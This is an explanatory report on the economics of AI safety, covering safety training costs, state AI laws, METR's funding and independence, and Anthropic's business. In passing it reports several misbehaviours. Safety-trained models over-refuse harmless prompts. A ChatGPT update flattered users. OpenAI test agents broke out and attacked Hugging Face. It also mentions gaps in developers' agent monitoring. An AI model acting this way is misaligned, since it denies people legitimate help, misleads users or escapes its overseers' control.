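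Training on short, stock refusals almost stopped the model from giving harmful answers, but it cut the model's reasoning score by about half, to 32.5. That is below the 40.8 that the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason. Examples in which the refusal followed a long chain of reasoning lowered the score less, but the model still answered almost a third of the harmful prompts. Customers would certainly notice the weaker model. The developer would hardly notice the computing bill, because the safety training took no more than 15 minutes on eight processors in both cases.

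Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that the damage came from training a model on text that another model had written. They had the model rewrite the safety examples in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten version. This recovered most of the loss from the short refusals. With a different set of examples, STAR-1, it recovered only 3.4 of the 17 points lost.

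*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested a different training method, which adds a small set of parameters to the model and trains only those. The method largely avoided the tax across three model sizes, with slight losses on some coding and mathematics tests and gains on others.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on safety and reasoning problems together. At each step, they checked whether the change that would make the model safer would also worsen its reasoning. If so, they removed only the part of the change that conflicted with reasoning.

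| Study | Model and safety training | Average reasoning score | Safety result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, short refusals | 63.4 to 32.5 | Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | s1.1-32B, reasoned refusals | 63.4 to 56.3 | Harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, short refusals | 57.8 to 18.5 | Safe answers rose from 38.3% to 99.5% |
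| Xie and colleagues | s1.1-7B, short refusals rewritten by the model | 57.8 to 48.7 | Safe answers rose from 38.3% to 96.3% |
| Sun and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, conflicting changes removed | 65.5 to 64.8 | Average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8 |

The three studies used different tests, so scores can be compared only within each study. Even so, how much a model's scores drop depends on how the developer does the safety training. Sun and colleagues found no loss in a larger model with 14 billion parameters, whose average score rose from 73.4 to 73.8.

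An average can hide losses that matter to particular customers. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test, LiveCodeBench, fell from 39.8 to 33.7, which a company selling a programming assistant would care about. Sun and colleagues also tested the model on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Safety training raised its refusal rate on these from 4.7 to 47.7 per cent. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced the rate to 22.3 per cent.

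The safety scores in the main comparison match those of the version that refused almost half of these prompts, so the nearly unchanged reasoning average seems to come from that version too. Ordinary customers ask fewer questions that look dangerous, so the model would refuse them less often, but it might refuse a nurse who asks about lethal doses quite often.

Avoiding the tax also takes computing power. Sun and colleagues used 1,024 processors to apply their method to DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

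These researchers all worked with open models, most of them small. A frontier developer has better data and more staff, and would be unlikely to sell a model that had lost half of its reasoning ability. The largest losses are therefore good evidence of what crude methods do to a model, but not of what a careful developer gives up. The experiments also cover only training a model to handle harmful requests safely, not the cost of monitoring it after release or keeping it from acting outside its instructions.

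### Compliance costs and small firms

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites earlier estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost up to €400,000, or add up to 17 per cent to development costs. A cost of €400,000 would be 17 per cent of a project budget of about €2.4 million, but less than 0.1 per cent of a €500 million one. Frontier developers follow separate rules, so their actual costs would differ, but the comparison shows why a fixed cost is hardest on small firms.

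California and New York avoid most of this problem by exempting start-ups that train modest models. California's SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Utah's HB 286 has the same thresholds. New York's RAISE Act also uses them and exempts universities doing academic research, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

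Alexander's $25 million of testing would still cost a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold about 5 per cent of its revenue, compared with about 0.06 per cent for a developer with revenue of $40 billion. This difference could help the largest developers compete against smaller rivals, although a company with $500 million in revenue is well past the start-up stage.

SB 53 is also cheaper to comply with than the bill it replaced, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits, safety procedures before training began and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 dropped all three. Krishnan warns of a "regulatory ratchet", in which modest rules keep expanding. California first reduced its proposed requirements, but Illinois's new requirement for independent auditors gives his warning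 some support.

Opponents of state laws often cite larger figures for other rules. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce points to a Californian privacy rule on algorithms that officials expect to cost businesses over half a billion dollars. It covers companies that use AI in areas such as finance, healthcare and employment, and lets consumers opt out of some automated decisions. He also reports that 65 per cent of small businesses worry about the cost of conflicting state and local AI laws. This figure shows that the worry is common, but some of those businesses may be worried about laws that do not apply to them.

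Alexander agrees that rules for companies that use AI can be expensive. He criticises a 2024 Colorado law that would have made schools, hospitals and businesses assess every year whether their AI systems discriminate. Such a law applies to thousands of organisations with no compliance department, whereas SB 53 applies to a handful of the richest technology companies, so the cost of one is weak evidence about the cost of the other.

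Official estimates may also be wrong. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.* calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable". Its author asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours needed to follow two sets of rules, one of them California's privacy provisions. The chatbots consistently predicted higher costs than the official sources, and the author took this as a sign that officials underestimate. The comparison is weak evidence because nobody checked the chatbots' answers against what companies spent.

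### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by its chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion between 2026 and 2035. This is the largest number in the debate. CCIA is a trade group that lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive. The estimate covers the government's budget, so it doesn't measure what state laws cost a developer.

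Wagener expects $39 billion of the savings to come from cheaper government contracts. He says workers who use AI are 15 per cent more productive, and assumes, without any measurement to support it, that a single set of rules would raise AI use among the government's professional contractors by 20 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 3 per cent saving on $1.3 trillion of contracts.

The other $561 billion comes from taxes. Wagener starts from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035. That is about $660 billion a year by then. He assumes the government collects 17.3 per cent of the extra GDP in tax, then adds up the revenue over ten years.

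But Wagener credits preemption with the entire gain from AI. His table compares GDP with all of the forecast gain against GDP with none of it, as if Americans would get nothing from AI by 2035 unless Congress overrode state laws. His text makes a weaker claim, that state laws would push "most" of the benefits beyond the ten years. Even that needs evidence that state laws would slow adoption drastically, and he gives only reasons to expect some slowing. For example, vendors might have to build different features for different states, and the risk of lawsuits in one state might keep a product out of the others.

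The forecasters thought that generative AI as a whole might reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, but warned that it was too early to project the effect, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Wagener's tax figure for preemption alone is 40 per cent higher, at about $560 billion. Nobody has measured how much of the gain from AI would come from preemption, but if it were a tenth, his method would give about $56 billion in tax revenue.

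Wagener had also published a much lower estimate six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), which put the savings at up to $269 billion. Between May and November, he lowered his estimate of the savings on contracts from $65 billion to $39 billion and raised his estimate of the tax revenue from $204 billion to $561 billion. The tax estimate rose because he used a different forecast of AI's effect on the economy and added up the gains differently.

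Even if Wagener's $600 billion estimate were right, the FRONTIER Act would not produce that amount. Wagener assumes that Congress overrides all state laws that single out AI, including those on how ordinary businesses use it. The Act covers only frontier developers, so it would leave most of those laws in place.

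## How much safety will the profit motive pay for?

Profit motivates companies to pay for a good deal of safety work, mainly to stop their products from failing customers. It motivates them to pay for much less work that protects people who aren't customers, and very little that produces public knowledge nobody can sell. Charities and governments pay for some of the rest.

### Zuckerberg's case for the market

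Mark Zuckerberg argued that market incentives favour alignment in a post on X on 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei published his call for a slowdown. According to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, he said people won't want agents that are misaligned with them, which gives developers "a strong natural incentive" to align their models. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote.

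Alignment is part of an AI agent's quality as a product, so developers have a commercial incentive to improve it. An agent that books the wrong flight is both misaligned and useless, and its user finds out quickly. The incentive should grow as agents become more capable, because people risk much more by letting an agent use their email and bank account than by asking a chatbot a question. A developer can therefore sell far more if people trust its agent to work without supervision.

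Zuckerberg cited Meta's own conduct in support of the argument. Meta delayed Muse without first asking other developers to do the same. According to The Free Press Journal's *Trust & Alignment Are Quickly Becoming The Most Important Capabilities*, he also said that Meta has committed most of its computing power to serving users rather than to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. He considers this one of the safer ways to develop AI and thinks other developers could make the same commitment. But the commitment probably costs Meta little, because Meta earns its money from its users. A developer that hopes to get ahead by automating its own research has a commercial incentive to use its computing power for that instead.

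Users can also reject only the products they use. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how the OpenAI agents that broke out in July spent several days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing these agents, so no customer could punish it by cancelling a subscription. It had other reasons to prevent the attack, such as avoiding embarrassment and possible lawsuits, but Zuckerberg's main argument doesn't apply to a model that the company hasn't released.

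### A model with one provider and several clients

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out mathematically how much safety the profit motive would buy in a simple market where one provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses. His example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot saves them money but sometimes gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation.

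In the model, accidents cost the agencies money and cost the provider nothing directly. The provider still has a reason to make the chatbot safer, because it can charge more for a chatbot that causes its clients less trouble. The companies make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training data to pay for.
2. The provider bargains with each client separately over an access fee.
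3. Each client decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The clients decide how much to sell, knowing that they compete for the same customers.

Each company maximises its own profit at every step. A client's cost of producing one unit, such as one holiday booking, is

a + b / (k + p^ρ)^β

where k is the client's own safety data and p is the provider's. The cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model is a, and b is the extra cost of accidents that more training could prevent. The exponent β describes how quickly more data reduces these accidents. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the preventable cost. If β is 0.5, halving it takes four times as much data.

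The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general examples are less useful to a travel agency than questions from its own customers. If ρ is 0.5, for instance, 10,000 of the provider's examples are only as useful as 100 of the agency's own.

Each client adds safety data until one more example would cost more than it saves. That point is the client's target, and the client pays only for the data still needed to reach it after the provider's contribution. If the provider does more, the client does correspondingly less, and if the provider reaches the target alone, the client stops paying for safety data.

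### Why clients spend more and the provider may spend less

Competition makes the clients spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. When one travel agency reduces its accident costs, it can sell more holidays, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The agency counts these customers as a gain and ignores what its rivals lose. But the rivals do the same, so much of the gain cancels out, even though every agency has paid for the data.

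The effect can be large. Suppose there are five clients, β is 1, and their products are moderately similar (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). His formulas then give each client a safety target about 1.5 times the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

This supports Zuckerberg's view, at least for businesses that bear the cost of their own accidents. But the level that maximises industry profit is a low standard. Tsoy also calculates a higher one, which maximises industry profit plus the benefit consumers get from the products. With five clients, the target is about 3 per cent below this higher level, and with ten it is about 3 per cent above it. Even the higher level leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy includes that harm in an appendix, the best level of safety rises, provided that training can prevent most of the harm.

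Adding competitors doesn't always improve safety either. Each client then sells less, so it saves less by preventing accidents, and its own target falls.

The provider has a different problem, which is that it pays for its safety data before it negotiates fees, and each client then agrees to pay only part of what the extra safety is worth. With equal bargaining power and a flat subscription, the provider receives half of the benefit. If ρ is 0.5, it would then collect only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry, as long as clients still add their own. The clients would be better off if they all paid the provider to collect more data, but they don't make that deal because each negotiates separately.

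The provider's low spending reduces safety only if the clients don't make up for it. If they do, total safety still reaches their target, and the only loss is that the industry pays more than it needed to. If the clients have stopped adding data, the shortfall remains. I expect this second case to be common, because a small travel agency, for example, probably has no staff who can train a model.

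### Standards and subsidies

A minimum standard for the clients changes nothing if they already exceed it. If the standard is higher than their target, they have to add data, and the provider adds at least as much as it did before. A moderate standard for the provider shifts some of the work from the clients to the provider, as long as the clients are still adding data. The provider's data serves every client at once, so the industry saves money while total safety stays the same.

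Stricter standards raise safety but reduce profits, so the clients may stop using AI or the provider may leave the market. In Tsoy's model, a minimum standard never makes the products less safe, whereas weak rules can do so in an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari.

A subsidy works only if it goes to the right company. While the clients are adding data, subsidising them raises total safety, but subsidising the provider just lets the clients cut back. Once the clients have stopped adding data, the subsidy has to go to the provider. Either way, the government has to fund it, though it could raise some of the money by taxing the same companies.

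Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risk. His formula covers errors such as toxic language and unqualified advice, which become rarer as training data grows, and counts them only if they cost a client money. He also assumes that clients are similar, regulators enforce the rules perfectly, and AI doesn't drive any client out of business. He has no data from real companies. The model is therefore a good guide to which companies have too little reason to invest, but it can't show how large the shortfall is.

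### When other people bear the harm

The size of the shortfall depends heavily on how much of the harm the company itself pays for. Here is an illustrative example with invented numbers. A company spends n on safety, and its product then causes harm of 100/n. The company bears a share s of that harm, through lost customers, for example, or compensation. It chooses n to make its own total cost as small as possible:

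n + s · 100/n

The cheapest choice for the company is to spend 10 times the square root of s.

| Share of the harm the company bears | Safety spending | Harm | Spending plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Half | 7.1 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| A tenth | 3.2 | 31.6 | 34.8 |
| A hundredth | 1 | 100 | 101 |

A company that bears half of the harm comes fairly close to the best result for everyone. A company that bears a tenth still spends about a third of the ideal amount on safety, but it causes more than three times as much harm as it would if it spent the ideal amount. Spending one more unit would reduce harm by about 7.6, but the company itself would save only 0.76, less than the one unit spent, so it has no financial reason to do so.

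Several market failures in the *International AI Safety Report* amount to reasons why s is low. If a harm is diffuse, each victim loses too little to sue. If a harm is delayed, the managers who saved the money may have left by the time it appears. If a harm is hard to trace, victims may not know which company to blame.

Customers may also fail to notice a danger to themselves, as with the chatbots whose warm tone hid their extra errors. In that case, a company that spends 10 on safety sells no more than a rival that spends 3.

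Very large disasters lower s further, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If an accident did a hundred times as much damage as the company could pay for, s would be at most a hundredth. Stricter liability can raise s, but only up to that limit.

Nobody has measured s for a frontier developer, and it surely varies by harm. Zuckerberg's argument works well if s is close to 1 for the harms that matter most. A value close to 1 is plausible when an agent loses its user's money, but much less so when it helps a stranger build a weapon.

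### Work that no company would buy

Some valuable safety work has no obvious buyer. If a developer finds a better way to detect deception in its models and publishes it, every rival can use the method for free. The developer could keep the method secret, but then its rivals' models would stay less safe. Publishing can improve the developer's reputation, but that benefit is usually much smaller than the benefit to everyone who uses the research.

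Companies also have little reason to pay for tests whose results might embarrass them. *Why donate?*, by METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, reports that experienced open-source programmers in its randomised trial consistently overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity. A company that sells coding assistants would be very unlikely to commission that study. It might run a similar trial privately to improve its product, but it wouldn't need to tell customers the result.

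Incident investigations have a similar problem. After an accident, a developer needs to know what went wrong but may prefer that nobody else finds out. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. OpenAI had some commercial incentive to cooperate, since an outside investigation can help restore trust after a public scandal. That incentive would be much weaker for an accident that no outsider had noticed.

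Work on distant risks is perhaps the hardest to sell. METR studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. If this work prevented a disaster ten years from now, everyone would benefit, including rival developers and people who have never used AI. But no single company would gain enough this year to justify paying for it.

### Who pays for METR and the UK AI Security Institute

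Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR in 2022. METR relies on donations from foundations and individuals, earns a little from advising the European AI Office, and says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had secured about $71 million in new commitments over the previous six months. Scott Alexander's guess that METR spends $5 million a year now looks out of date, although donors may spread the money over several years.

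The UK AI Security Institute is a government body funded by taxpayers, so no developer can cut its budget. It also funds METR, so British public money helps pay for an American charity's evaluations. This makes sense if the results are useful to everyone, because a government has as much reason as a foundation to fund work that the market won't.

However, even a well-funded evaluator needs access to the developer's models, internal records and staff. Unless a law requires the developer to grant that access, charities and government institutes both need the developer's consent.

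METR's early work shows how little access a developer may offer. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that its tests of GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered audits. It had run them under confidentiality agreements, without the access needed for a proper evaluation or the right to publish its findings. It described them as informal pilots that did not provide meaningful oversight.

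METR's access has improved a great deal since then. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR may publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can redact some material, such as customer data and certain details of how its models work, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

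Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people. This gives Anthropic a reason to cooperate with an evaluator. But donors fund METR, and Anthropic agreed to the access voluntarily.

### Is METR independent?

In a post on X, David Sacks told frontier developers to stop pretending that the evaluator METR is independent "when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", Asianet Newsable reported. He also objected to having the same evaluators police competitors that aren't at the frontier.

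METR's funding rules partly address this charge. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of frontier developers. The rule on employee donations seems to have been looser once. Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to them if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. But METR still uses large amounts of free computing from the developers, which it would otherwise have to buy.

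Kevin Bass, a Substack author, alleged a more indirect link. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, he claims that METR ultimately relies on Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder whose charitable foundation holds Anthropic shares. Bass says those shares help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations that support METR.

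Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz says his foundation holds all the shares and he does not personally benefit from them, and the head of Coefficient Giving says his organisation did not receive them. METR's list of supporters names neither organisation, but the list is incomplete. Even if Bass is right about the money, he would still need to show that it affected METR's findings.

The evidence of personal ties is stronger, because some of it comes from METR. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also shares a research centre with staff from some developers. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

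Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds the same pattern among other evaluators. He points out that many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum share board members, former employers and donors. For example, the head of the evaluator Guidelight used to advise OpenAI and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds also support METR. People who understand frontier models well enough to test them have often worked for the companies that build them, so a ban on such ties would leave few qualified evaluators.

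METR's need for access is a more serious problem than its friendships, since it would remain even if METR hired only people with no friends at the AI companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that METR's work depends on good relations with companies. This dependence influenced the design of the exercise, which let companies withdraw silently, and made METR less willing to challenge redactions.

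Voluntary access again proved limited in November, when Anthropic redacted much of a METR report that found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The finding was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive wanted a slowdown, but investors may have liked it, since the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

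METR has also published unflattering findings about AI developers. Its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood later found a number of vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring too. This is decent evidence that METR doesn't simply protect Anthropic, although both companies had agreed to the tests.

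Sacks is therefore right about the personal ties, but nobody has shown that these ties distorted METR's results. His charge is also an odd argument for relying on the market, because developers currently choose their evaluators and decide what to show them. Someone who distrusts the results has a reason to want evaluators with a legal right of access.

### Should charities leave profitable safety work to companies?

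According to the counterfactual argument, donors and researchers who want to reduce harm from AI should decide which work to support by asking what would happen without them. If companies will fund profitable safety work anyway, a donation to that work mostly replaces the companies' own money. The donation would do more good where companies have no reason to pay.

For instance, the company in the illustrative example bears a tenth of the harm and wants 3.2 units of safety work. If a charity pays for 3 of them, the company reduces its own spending to 0.2. Harm stays at 31.6, so the charity has in effect given 3 units to the shareholders. Tsoy's clients also do less when the provider does more.

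This argument accepts much of what Zuckerberg says about incentives, but it counts against the extreme view that people who care about AI safety should oppose unprofitable safety work. If the market takes care of the profitable safety work, their help is most needed with the unprofitable work.

One objection is that companies and charities rarely do the same work, even when they call it by the same name. A company's own evaluation may be easier to pass, for example. A company also can't get an independent review from its own staff. Anthropic already had people working on the security of its monitoring when METR's employee found new holes in it.

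Leaving safety research to companies can also delay it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research, and a donor who had refused to fund it, expecting companies to do so eventually, might have delayed it by years. The donor would also have needed to predict what companies would want, which is hard in a field that changes so quickly.

The argument also tends to overlook the shortage of researchers. Barnes wrote that rapidly rising pay at AI companies made it harder for METR to recruit, and in 2026 METR was still struggling to hire enough researchers. If METR uses a donation to hire someone who would otherwise have done safety work at a developer, the developer's safety team loses that person, so the donation's value depends on how much more good the researcher does at METR.

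Finally, some work has no buyer because it isn't useful, so a donor can't assume that a project is valuable just because companies refuse to fund it. The donor needs evidence that the project changes what developers or governments do. METR has such evidence. It developed an early version of a policy under which developers strengthen their safeguards as tests show their models becoming more capable, and many developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. This charitable work probably led companies to spend more on safety themselves, which is the opposite of what the counterfactual argument predicts.

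## Does safety help an AI company compete?

Safety work that makes a model more useful helps its developer compete. A reputation for safety probably wins some customers too, but that is much harder to show, because Anthropic, the developer best known for safety, has also sold some of the best models for writing code. It is harder still to know whether safety rules for every developer would lead more people to use AI, and most of the evidence comes from other industries.

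People who believe in complementarity, the claim that more safety makes a company or a country more competitive, often treat these as one idea. But each needs different evidence:

- To show that safety work improves the product, researchers can train a model with and without it and ask people which version they prefer.
- To show that a reputation for safety wins customers, researchers would need two products that work equally well, and buyers who choose the one from the more trusted company. A scandal can also serve as a test, provided that little else changes at the same time.
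- To show that common rules enlarge the market, researchers would need to compare the use of AI in similar places with and without the rules.

Researchers have run many of the training experiments, but the other comparisons are rare.

### Safety work that improves the product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-documented case. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train versions of GPT-3. Human raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger, with 175 billion. On tasks based on a given text, such as summarising it, the trained models made things up about half as often as GPT-3.

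Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that the effect of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on a model's abilities depended on the model's size. It made their smaller models worse at standard language tests. Their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before when they were given no worked examples, and no worse when they were given some.

Businesses pay for more reliable AI models. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, said in an interview for *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* (Kahn, 2025) that many customers choose the company's Claude models because they follow instructions and rarely make things up.

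A method that makes a model both safer and more capable has a negative alignment tax, and a developer that leaves it out ends up with a worse product. In *The Case for a Negative Alignment Tax* (2024), Berg, Rosenblatt and de Lucena argue that researchers should look for more such methods. These methods are attractive because even a developer with no interest in safety would adopt them, without anyone having to write or enforce a rule.

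Sceptics doubt that RLHF makes a model safe in the sense that matters. Raters can reward only what looks good to them, and Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that flatters their opinion to a correct one. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025 with a ChatGPT update that praised almost anything users said. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small trial suggested that users liked it, and OpenAI released the update. It withdrew the update within days, after users mocked it in public.

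The market worked faster in that case than any regulator would have. But users complained because the flattery was ridiculous. If the update had been only slightly more flattering than the old version, they might have gone on enjoying it.

More useful models may also speed up AI development and leave less time to solve the remaining safety problems. For this reason, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) argues that safety researchers should avoid work that mainly makes models more capable. RLHF is a doubtful success by that standard, since it helped turn language models into a mass-market product.

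Some safety work will always require some sacrifice, such as delaying a launch to fix a fault. In the experiments on reasoning models, the best methods reduced the loss of ability from safety training to almost nothing. That removes a reason for companies to skip the training, but it doesn't give customers a reason to prefer the safer model.

### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic is the obvious company to study to learn whether a reputation for safety is profitable. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it emphasized commercial products too much. In 2024, co-founder Jack Clark described the company's essential bet to Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*: "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money".

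Anthropic has made more money since then. Its prospectus for its first public share sale, published in October 2026, gave its revenue up to June (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites Bloomberg for the third-quarter figure.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
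| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.8 billion |

The prospectus also shows a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). That loss is weak evidence about whether the business works, because the company's rising valuation made its convertible notes (loans that investors can exchange for shares) much more valuable, and accountants record that increase as a loss. Anthropic's operating loss was $693 million.

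Anthropic's share of the business market is less certain. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, Anthropic had about a third of that market, OpenAI 25 per cent and Google about 20 per cent, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and OpenAI disputes the numbers. Kahn also cites figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors that summer. By those figures, Anthropic's sales to businesses that build on its models were $3.1 billion, slightly more than OpenAI's $2.9 billion. Anthropic's total revenue for the first half of 2025 was only $1.16 billion, so the $3.1 billion is probably an annualised rate or a forecast.

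Some of these customers seem to care about safety. Nick Johnston of the software company Salesforce told Kahn that the company's customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. Kahn adds that independent safety tests support their view. This is the best evidence that a reputation for safety is valuable, although Salesforce has invested in Anthropic and so has an interest in praising it. Banks and hospitals have to answer to regulators when private data leaks, which may be why they worry about security more than other buyers do.

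### Coding and other explanations

Most of the buyers Kahn interviewed talked about performance. Figma, a design software company, chose Claude for a tool that builds apps from written instructions because Claude wrote better code. IBM wanted help with COBOL, an old programming language that banks still use and few programmers know. Microsoft, a large investor in OpenAI, used only OpenAI's models in its office software until it found that Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Kahn concludes that Claude has won business customers largely because it does their work better, above all in coding.

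Anthropic's partnerships also helped. Amazon committed to invest $8 billion in the company and made Claude easy to use on its cloud service, the world's largest. Another reason given in the prospectus is that people who try Claude on their own then persuade their employers to buy it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The magazine also reports that two business clients, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of revenue. Neither identity is confirmed, but if one is SpaceX, coding probably explains much of that revenue, since SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that relies heavily on Claude.

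When Kahn wrote, Anthropic was growing even though its rivals' models were considerably cheaper. He thinks customers were paying extra for accuracy on important tasks, and he expects them to become less willing to do so as competing models catch up.

Coding ability and safety partly overlap as explanations for Anthropic's sales, because a model that writes good code has to do what the programmer meant. Some of Claude's advantage may come from alignment research. If so, Anthropic's sales support the claim that safety work improves the product, but a rival with no reputation for safety could still win the same customers by building an equally reliable model.

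The third quarter of 2026 gives a rough way to separate the effect of a reputation for safety from that of model quality. Anthropic was still the developer best known for safety, but its growth slowed from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, attributes this mainly to the models, saying that customers disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Buyers evidently want the newest model, and Anthropic's reputation did not protect it when a rival's model was better.

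This evidence is only suggestive. Growth of 45 per cent in three months is still very fast, no company can grow by 145 per cent a quarter for long, and businesses may use less AI in the summer. A few loyal customers might also have left if Anthropic had been less trusted.

Anthropic's leaders have described safety as both an advantage and a burden. Dario Amodei told Kahn about "synergies" between safety research and models that appeal to businesses. A few months later, he said that the company was under great commercial pressure and made things harder for itself "because we have all this safety stuff we do" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). The prospectus also includes a warning that Anthropic's models may improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals because of its safety measures, Yeni Şafak reported. Amodei's remark is the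 better evidence, because lawyers list even remote risks in a prospectus. Both descriptions can be true, since some safety measures improve the product and others only delay it.

### Who else notices a reputation

A reputation for safety also affects how politicians see a company. Kahn reports that senior officials in the Trump administration ranged from sceptical to hostile towards Anthropic's views on safety and regulation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the Pentagon, Amodei's reputation and human extinction among the risks to the business.

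Consumers may have reacted differently. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, citing Axios, says Anthropic rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after it refused the Pentagon's demands. But the app is free to download, and some people may have been curious about the company because the dispute kept it in the news.

Anthropic also competes for staff. According to Kahn, its mission helped it keep researchers while Meta was reportedly offering some of them hundreds of millions of dollars. If that is right, Anthropic's reputation for safety has a commercial benefit that customer surveys don't measure, because a developer that loses its best researchers will soon have a worse model.

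Investors have a direct reason to object to expensive safety work. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, tells them that the company is legally required to balance their financial interests against the interests of other people it affects. At the expected price of $70 to $78, the shares on offer were worth roughly $58 billion to $64 billion. Anthropic clearly did not think a commitment to safety would drive investors away, since it planned a sale of that size. However, Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to give up for safety. If the company expected investors to pay more for its shares because of that willingness, it would have a reason to advertise it.

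### Why airlines stopped advertising safety

Drawing attention to safety can also remind people of danger. *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) compares AI companies with airlines, which almost never advertise their safety. It cites the historian Richard Popp, who found that by the 1930s airlines avoided showing mountains, large bodies of water, night flights or maintenance work in their advertisements because these might make people think of a crash.

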